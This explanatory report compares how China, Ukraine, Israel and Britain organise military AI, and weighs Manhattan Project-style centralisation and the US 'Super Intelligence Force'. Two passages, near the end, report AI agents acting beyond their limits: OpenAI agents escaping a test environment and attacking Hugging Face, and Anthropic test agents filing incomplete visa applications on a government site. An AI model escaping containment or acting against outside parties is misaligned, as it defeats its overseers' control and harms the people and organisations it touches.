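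*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 requests for bids from the same two years, which show what the PLA wanted to buy. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapon. The PLA often stated its needs openly, such as a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Probasco and colleagues think it did so to attract companies that had never worked with it, but foreign analysts could read the requests too. The requests are no longer online, so the findings are hard to check. The two CSET studies also come from overlapping teams using the same kind of public record, so they do not independently confirm each other.

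### Who sees the whole in China, and who can refuse

Party control should in principle give China's leaders a complete view, because no company can appeal to a rival branch of government, but it doesn't guarantee that they receive honest reports. *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) describes a military that is adopting AI while Xi removes its senior officers. After officials announced investigations of two top generals in January 2026, only Xi and one other member of the Central Military Commission formed in 2022 remained. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's summary of the article, *Китай хоче замінити генералів штучним інтелектом, і це рецепт катастрофи*, Lim's main worry is that officers who fear punishment may exaggerate how ready their units are, and that an AI system using their reports will repeat the exaggeration and make it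 seem objective.

Lim infers his argument about false reports from how purges affect people, and he has not shown that any particular system received bad data. He has better evidence about doctrine. The number of articles in the military's newspaper affirming that commanders make the final decision rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. This shows what the PLA tells its officers, but not how they use the software. Probasco and colleagues add that the PLA wants decision-support systems partly to make up for weaknesses it perceives in its officers, who would then be less able to notice when the software is wrong.

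A Chinese company can usually avoid military work by not bidding for it. CNAS found that the government relied more on incentives than on force, and that many technology firms stayed away because commercial customers paid better and the licensing and secrecy rules were burdensome. Firms that do take military work can gain subsidies, prestige and higher profit margins, according to McFaul and colleagues.

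A Chinese developer that publicly forbade the PLA certain uses of its technology would have little legal protection, whereas Anthropic was able to sue the Pentagon over its terms and win one of two cases. CNAS points out that the Chinese Communist Party does not need a law to make a company hand over its technology. CNAS thinks this hurts China as well as the company, because engineers may hold back their best work if the state or a state-owned rival can take it.

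### Ukraine's small makers and shared data

Ukraine's defence ministry works with many small companies and gives them a large supply of recent combat data, which few developers elsewhere have. It works with them mainly through Brave1, a government-backed cluster that supports defence start-ups and connects them with the armed forces. In January 2026 Brave1 and Palantir opened the Dataroom, a secure online workspace where Ukrainian firms can train and test models on military data, according to Military Times' *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (2026).

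Soldiers collect images of Russian drones, which Ukraine's Brave1 Dataroom project organises into sets of ordinary and thermal pictures. Companies must pass a security check before they can use these pictures, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. They can then develop software that recognises attack drones or steers interceptors towards them. Digital State UA's *Ukraine Launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to Train AI Models* lists the armed forces and a research institute of defence intelligence among the partners. More than 100 companies were training models there by the time dev.ua published *In the joint project of Palantir and the Ministry of Defense*.

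The makers also learn from the units that use their products. *Brave1 Dataroom*, from razomua.media, describes a planned dashboard that would give manufacturers information about their own drones. Brave1 also runs an online market where units order drones. Under a government scheme, units earn points for strikes confirmed on video and spend them in this market. A maker whose drones fail will therefore lose orders quickly, even without an official test report. However, the scheme favours results that a camera can record, and a drone that jams enemy radios or carries medicine may be just as useful without producing such a video.

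Sharing data saves each small firm the cost of collecting and labelling its own. It also lets officials compare products on the same images. But models trained on the same data can have the same weaknesses, so a hundred of them might fail together if Russia changes a drone's shape or heat signature. DefenseMirror's *Ukrainian MoD, Palantir Tech Developing Drone Detection Models Using Russian War Data* reports that the images cover different weather, times of day and sensors. This variety reduces the risk of failure in known conditions, but not against a new drone design.

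Nearly all of this information comes from Ukrainian officials, Palantir's partners or news reports that repeat their claims. The number of companies measures interest in the Dataroom. To learn whether it produces better interceptors, someone would have to test models trained with and without its data against real drones.

The weak point in Ukraine's arrangement is its reliance on one foreign company, Palantir. Palantir supplies the Dataroom's software, and the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says its technology also helps to plan strikes deep inside Russia, according to a Meduza headline in the OECD's *Ukraine Deepens AI Defense Cooperation with Palantir* (2026). If Palantir withdrew, or the US government told it to, Ukraine would have to rebuild both services during a war. Ukraine's own battlefield system, Delta, gives it some protection. It can also bargain with its combat data, which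 an American company could not easily get elsewhere. In a news report carried by LexisNexis, Fedorov offered to train models jointly with foreign partners on millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights.

### Israel's military developers and foreign clouds

In Israel, parts of the armed forces write important AI software themselves. The Guardian reported in 2024 that Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, developed Lavender, a system that identifies suspected militants. Another system, the Gospel, recommends buildings as targets. When developers and users belong to the same organisation, an analyst can report a fault directly to the programmer, who already has the necessary clearance and can fix it without negotiating a contract amendment. But in-house development doesn't produce the contract notices and supplier disputes that have revealed much about American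 projects, which helps to explain why most public knowledge of these systems comes from journalists and their anonymous sources.

The units still need more computing power than they own. Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government, including the defence establishment, under Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion awarded in 2021. A finance ministry lawyer told the Israeli press at the time that the terms barred the companies from shutting the service down or denying it to particular government bodies. If so, Israel had anticipated pressure on its suppliers from employees and campaigners, and used the contract to limit the companies' ability to refuse service.

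Microsoft had more freedom. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. On 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review with the law firm Covington & Burling, and said its standard terms prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September it disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, including that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services.

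Microsoft could enforce its terms because the data were on its own computers. Anthropic lacked that power once Claude was running on a classified American network. But Microsoft opened its review only after a newspaper published the story, and it acted 50 days after publication, when the data had probably already gone. According to the Guardian's later report, excerpted in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF’s access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions.

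Microsoft's refusal was also narrow. Its cybersecurity services to Israel continued, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025), and Amnesty International noted that the company still supplied the defence ministry with other products. The episode shows that a cloud host can refuse a military customer, but it is much weaker evidence that refusing ends the activity, since storage is one of the easiest layers to buy from another company.

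### Britain's central policy and American suppliers

Britain's Ministry of Defence sets policy on military AI centrally, but the armed services run many of the projects. The ministry's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) introduced a Defence AI Centre to support work across the forces. A directive of November 2024, JSP 936, required each part of the ministry to appoint a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. These documents assign duties, but they cannot show whether the officers have the staff or authority to stop a bad project.

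Parliament has been less confident than the ministry. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) judged that Britain could become an excellent place for defence AI companies, but the sector was under-developed and needed the ministry's help to grow. The committee took evidence from companies that would gain from more spending, but its conclusion is still credible because its members had no product to sell and could question officials in public.

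American companies fill part of the gap. In September 2025 the ministry announced a partnership with Palantir, which promised to invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain. The ministry and Palantir would look for military uses of AI and data worth up to £750 million over five years. That month the ministry also announced a £400 million contract with Google's cloud business.

This gives the US government influence over British projects that it does not have over Chinese ones. The AUKUS exemption does not oblige American firms to keep supplying British firms, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models also applied to allied countries.

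Britain will have to decide how much of this dependence to accept as it builds its "digital targeting web", a network meant to connect sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027. The ministry has promised more than £1 billion for it. Britain's reliance will depend largely on whether the ministry owns the interfaces, as the US Air Force does for its unmanned jets, or leaves them to an American software supplier.

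## The atomic bomb project and proposals to centralise AI

None of these countries has put all its military AI work under a single authority. The United States once did this for the atomic bomb, and some American officials now want to treat AI in a similar way. The wartime programme, the Manhattan Project, also relied on companies and universities for most of its work, but one Army officer directed all of them and the government owned what they made.

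### One authority and many contractors

The officer was Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen construction of the Pentagon. He took charge in September 1942 and reported to a small committee of scientists and senior officers. He chose sites, signed contracts, set the secrecy rules and could claim scarce supplies ahead of other war programmes. The work took place at more than 30 sites, three of which mattered most.

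| Site | Main task | Who ran it | Cost to the end of 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriching uranium | Tennessee Eastman, Union Carbide and others | $1.19 billion |
| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium | Du Pont | $390 million |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and assembling the bombs | University of California | $74 million |

*Atomic Audit* (1998), a study of nuclear spending edited by Stephen Schwartz, puts the atomic bomb project's total cost at about $1.9 billion, or around $35 billion in today's money. About 84% of this went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the explosive material, and 4% went to Los Alamos, which designed the weapon. According to Vincent Jones's *Manhattan* (1985), the Army's official history, the workforce peaked at about 129,000 in June 1944, and roughly two-thirds were construction workers. Many people stayed only briefly, and the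 historian Alex Wellerstein estimates that about half a million worked on the project at some point.

Du Pont, a chemical company, had faced public anger over its profits from the First World War and did not want to look like an arms dealer. It agreed to design, build and run Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, gave up any patents and left in 1946. Although the project was centrally controlled, Du Pont's engineers had room to question the physicists' design, and they gave the reactors about a third more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for. In September 1944 the first reactor lost power because a by-product was absorbing neutrons, and the spare channels let the operators add enough fuel to keep it running.

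Groves also paid for competing methods. Oak Ridge enriched uranium in three ways, and by 1945 its plants worked in sequence, each further enriching the output of the one before. Los Alamos began with a simple bomb design in which a gun fires one piece of material into another. In 1944 its scientists found that this design would not work with Hanford's plutonium, and they moved most of their effort to a harder one they were already studying.

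### Secrecy inside the project

Groves wanted people to know everything they needed for their own job and nothing else, a rule still applied today as "need to know". Operators at Oak Ridge watched dials for months without knowing that they were enriching uranium.

This ignorance could be dangerous. Richard Feynman, a physicist at Los Alamos, later recalled that a colleague visited Oak Ridge and found staff storing uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction. They didn't know how the material behaved near water because that was part of the bomb's secret physics. Feynman had to go there and explain it. His instructions were to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told.

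Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, obtained an exception for his laboratory. Its scientists could discuss almost all of the work with one another and attend a weekly colloquium, because designers cannot help with problems they don't know about. Groves accepted this but kept the laboratory isolated and had officers censor its mail.

Congress knew very little about the atomic bomb project. The War Department hid the early spending in general Army budgets. In 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and his colleagues briefed seven congressional leaders, and a few more of Congress's 531 members visited Oak Ridge in 1945. Senator Harry Truman led a committee that investigated waste in war contracts, but in 1943 he agreed to Stimson's request not to investigate the project. He received a full account only after he became president in April 1945.

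Soviet intelligence knew far more than Congress did. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Groves had relied on Britain to vet him. Theodore Hall, another physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also supplied information from the laboratory. George Koval spied at Oak Ridge despite its strict compartmentalisation, but the most valuable leaks came from Los Alamos, where scientists could see the whole design.

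The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Soviet officials also found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, which Soviet scientists said saved them about a year. Groves had expected a Soviet bomb to take up to 20 years, partly because he thought the West controlled most of the good ore.

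### The Atomic Energy Acts

After the war, the Army supported a bill that would have given it a strong role in atomic energy. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against the bill, and Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead. The act created the Atomic Energy Commission, led by five civilians whom the president chose and the Senate confirmed. The commission took over the laboratories and factories on 1 January 1947. At first it also kept physical custody of the bombs, while the armed services had only a liaison committee to represent them.

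The act made the government the sole owner of **fissile material**, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and of nearly all the plants that could make it in quantity. It also created **Restricted Data**, a category covering all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using that material for power. Unlike other secrets, which an official has to classify, this information was secret from the moment somebody thought of it, even in a private office, until the commission released it.

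Companies and universities continued to do the work. The University of California kept running Los Alamos, General Electric took over Hanford from Du Pont, and a subsidiary of the telephone company AT&T later managed the Sandia weapons laboratory. The government owned the sites and the products, and it could replace the organisation managing a laboratory without moving the laboratory.

Congress made sure it was much better informed about atomic work than it had been during the war. A Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, handled all atomic legislation, and the commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". Concentrating expertise and authority in the committee left few other members of Congress able to challenge it, and it became a strong supporter of nuclear power. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

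The 1954 act loosened the state's monopoly so that companies could build and run power reactors under licence. It also let the government share more with allies, after the first act had cut off even Britain, a wartime partner. The government owned the fuel until a 1964 law allowed private ownership. In 1974 Congress split up the commission, largely because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

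### Controls that needed a scarce material

Some of these controls worked because fissile material was scarce, expensive and hard to hide. Others depended only on law or organisation.

| Control | What it rested on | Prospects for AI |
|---|---|---|
| State ownership of fissile material | Scarce material | Possible for processors; very hard for weights that others can copy |
| Accounts of every kilogram | Scarce material | Officials can count processors, but a copied model leaves no gap |
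| Licences for reactors | Law, helped by large and visible plants | Possible for the largest data centres and training runs |
| Information secret from its creation | Law | Difficult, because much of the knowledge is public |
| A civilian commission | Law | Possible |
| Government laboratories run by contractors | Organisation and public ownership | Possible for new laboratories; expensive for existing ones |
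| A joint congressional committee | Organisation | Possible |

AI differs most from plutonium in how easily people can copy it. Stealing the roughly six kilograms of plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb would have deprived the Army of it, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so the owner may never notice.

Ownership is another difference. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times report from August 2026, observes that the state held nuclear weapons from the start, whereas private companies are building AI and selling it to everyone. In 1946 the US government already owned almost everything it wanted to control. To take over the AI laboratories now, it would have to pay their owners, because the Constitution requires compensation for property it takes. Anthropic alone was valued at almost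 $2 trillion in November, more than 50 times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money.

Civilian use would make a state monopoly on AI hard to keep. Congress loosened the government's monopoly on atomic energy after eight years to help an industry that did not yet exist. Hundreds of millions of people already use AI models, and companies depend on them for ordinary work. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* contrasts this widespread use with nuclear "surety", the American practice of keeping every weapon safe, secure and under positive control. AI companies earn money by distributing their product widely, so the same standard would destroy much of their business. Control can fail even in a laboratory, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. War on the Rocks sees this as a sign that surety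 will be harder to achieve for AI than for bombs.

The basic technology of nuclear weapons has changed little in 80 years, while many leading AI models change every week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Officials could hardly approve every change, so they would have to decide which ones needed approval, as with the drone's updates.

Secrecy from creation would be hard to apply to AI because much AI research is already public. It was hard to enforce even for nuclear weapons. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article that drew on public sources to describe the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. A similar rule could work for a military project's test results or training data, but it could hardly cover the general methods for training a model, which researchers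 in many countries know and publish.

### Computing capacity in place of uranium

Computing capacity is AI's closest equivalent to fissile material. Few companies can make the most advanced processors, and a data centre with tens of thousands of them is expensive, uses a lot of electricity and is difficult to hide. A government could own such centres, count the processors or require a licence for large training runs.

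A developer training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Biden administration's abandoned control on model weights, would need about 32,000 processors for 90 days if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. An inspector could find a site of that size. But if better methods halve the required computing each year, the developer could train an equally capable model with about 4,000 processors after three years and 1,000 after five. Weapons designers also learned to use less plutonium, but physics limits how far they can reduce the amount.

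Processors are also a weaker point of control because they have so many uses. A reactor that makes plutonium is unusual, but the same processor can train a targeting model or recommend films, so an inspector would have to learn what the owner is running on it. Controlling processors would also miss most of the narrow models in weapons. A company can train a small vision model for a drone on a few processors, and an enemy who steals the model can run it on a single processor.

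The gap between the United States and China gives some idea of how much a lead in chips helps. American experts quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer think that China is six months or less behind in the most advanced models, but probably years behind in making the chips. If both estimates are right, a long lead in chips has produced only a short lead in models. The evidence is imperfect because the controls on chips have been inconsistent. The Trump administration stopped sales of one Nvidia chip to China in April 2025, then allowed them that July in return for a share of the revenue. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also notes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, helped supply restricted chips to China. Tighter controls might have produced a longer lead, though they would also have given China more reason to develop its own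 chips.

### Proposals for one project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds people at all intellectual tasks. The proposal was less centralised than its name suggested. It asked Congress to fund multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give their supplies the Pentagon's highest priority rating. The government would have regained the purchasing power Groves had, but several companies could still have competed and owned their models. The commission did not propose that the state own the technology or make all knowledge of it secret.

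Officials in the Trump administration have used the same comparison. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to War on the Rocks. That November, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that described a race for "global technology dominance" (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*) and compared the task to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition (Common Dreams, *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*). FedScoop describes the mission as a single AI platform that combines the government's scientific data and the Energy Department's supercomputers with expertise from public and private bodies. The mission brings together resources the government already has, while the frontier laboratories remain private.

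Others do want the state to own the laboratories. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that should not be in the hands of "oligarchs". Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) notes that people use "nationalisation" loosely. Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, have asked for more government involvement, but neither has proposed state ownership. A government can pay for a model, run it, inspect it or insist that its data stay in the country without owning the developer.

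Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI want the government's help to escape lawsuits and financial trouble. He prefers a partnership between the state and software companies, which is also how Palantir earns much of its money. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects on principle, arguing that every major technological revolution leads to calls for central management or public ownership. This pattern is a reason to be sceptical of such calls, but Congress did nationalise atomic energy, so the pattern does not settle whether AI is also an exception.

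### One project against several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought considered whether Western governments should merge their efforts to build AGI. They tentatively concluded that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They found the effects on security and on the race with China harder to predict.

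One argument for a single project is that it would be more secure because there would be fewer targets to guard. Suppose five laboratories each have a 10% chance each year of losing their best model to a spy. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses its model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A single project would be safer on this measure unless its own risk rose above 41%. That could happen, because a rival state would concentrate its spies on it, and the stolen model would probably be better than any of the five. At least three spies worked at Los Alamos even though soldiers guarded the laboratory.

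A merged project might also be faster because it could pool the laboratories' computing. If five equal laboratories each triple their computing every year, merging would immediately give them as much as any one of them would take about 18 months to reach alone. That is longer than the estimated six-month American lead over China. But the gain comes only once, and the laboratories would lose time combining their staff, software and security rules. Engineers might also resign to avoid working for the government or the military. The present arrangement can also be fast. An unnamed Pentagon official told The New York Times that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release.

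A national project could ease the race to build advanced AI or intensify it. American laboratories would no longer have to rush out models ahead of domestic competitors, so they could spend longer on testing. But China might respond to an openly declared national project by speeding up its own. According to Common Dreams, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his co-authors Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang argue that any state that openly seeks a monopoly on superintelligence will provoke sabotage, including attacks on its data centres. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, responded to the 2024 commission by calling a race to AGI "a suicide race".

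The Manhattan Project began as a race against Nazi Germany. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written by the physicist Leo Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt of a possible German bomb. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. The project continued, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos because of this. A large programme can continue after the threat that justified it has gone. Centralised AI work might be even harder to stop, because China is a much stronger competitor than Germany turned out to be.

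The most serious objection to a national project is that it would concentrate power. War on the Rocks compares AI executives, who decide when to release dangerous models, with the American president, who can order a nuclear attack alone. Voters choose the president, and Congress can impeach him, while executives answer mainly to investors. On this argument, a national project would at least put an elected person in charge. But executives would no longer be able to refuse him. The Pentagon had to look for other suppliers when Google left Maven and when Anthropic rejected its terms. If the state owned the only advanced model, only its own staff could refuse. In July 1945, 70 scientists on the Manhattan Project signed a petition asking Truman to set moral limits on the bomb's use. They sent it through official channels, and he did not see it before the attack on Hiroshima.

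With a single project, one fault or bad decision could also affect many systems. Groves reduced this risk by funding several technical methods at once. A national AI project could do the same with rival teams, although teams that share data, computers and a director tend to make the same mistakes. The Pentagon replaced Claude with another supplier's model, but the armed forces could not make such a switch if the project produced only one model for them.

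The government could get some of a merger's benefits without merging the laboratories. It could require strong security at every laboratory, as Senators Banks and Gillibrand propose for large Pentagon suppliers, or license the largest training runs. Attackers would then have five targets instead of one, but the government would keep several possible suppliers. The argument for a single project is therefore strongest if separate laboratories cannot protect their models even under strict rules, and nobody has yet tried such rules on all of them.

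### The Super Intelligence Force

So far the Trump administration has moved towards inspecting private models. In June 2026 the president signed an order that encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The section on frontier models in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* assigns the work to the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, rather than to a single agency, in consultation with White House staff.

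In August, officials told the largest laboratories that the government would review whether new models could help make biological weapons or break into classified and nuclear networks. The review exempts open models, including Chinese ones, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. This exemption, too, results from the ease of copying, since officials have little control over a model that anyone can download.

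On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a committee of officials whose name uses his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael from the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Hegseth and Vice President JD Vance are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Trump also asked the force to consult AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported.

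El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'* notes that Trump's announcement did not specify the force's authority. The force will not operate as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton*. It adopted a charter at its first meeting on 15 October, which began a 120-day term that should end around 12 February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the members asked the president's science advisers to study three kinds of risk: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological and dual-use dangers, and the control of models. The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

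The task force has three committees. Michael leads the one on reporting, which will design a way for laboratories to warn the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. The other two cover critical infrastructure and law enforcement. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* quotes Clayton as saying that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would enforce the law against any wrongdoing. The Justice Department has since announced its own task force to coordinate AI cases and work with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Groves could give orders to his contractors, but Clayton's group mostly has to persuade other agencies to act.

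The group's leaders nevertheless speak as if they had more power. They warned companies that late notification and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* reports that Clayton called the government "the cop on the beat" after Anthropic's test agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website. He said officials had immediately told the company to help those affected and fix the problem. A company may well obey such an instruction even if the law doesn't require it to, especially after the government restricted Anthropic's models in June.

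The task force may recommend stronger rules. Its charter reportedly raises the question of whether laboratories should be legally required to report security incidents. Kupor wants officials to be able to verify the companies' safety claims, but he opposes a general slowdown because rivals would continue, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. For now, officials rely on a voluntary accord that six technology companies signed with Trump in September. The companies have promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. They want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 and assess whether they are keeping to the accord, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci*.

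The Pentagon renamed its CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, but the office's programmes, contracts and partnerships continued as before, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has criticised the Super Intelligence Force because Congress did not authorise it. A law gave the Atomic Energy Commission its powers, so a new president could not simply abolish it. Trump or the next president can disband the force or let it lapse.

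Some Democrats also want to revive the atomic regime's joint congressional committee, this time for AI. Senator Chris Van Hollen supported the idea, but on 1 December he lost the contest to lead his party in the Senate. Chuck Schumer, who won, has not said whether he supports it. In the House, some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. Few established committees dealt with atomic energy in 1946 and could resist a new one, whereas the armed services, intelligence, commerce and judiciary committees can all claim part of AI today.
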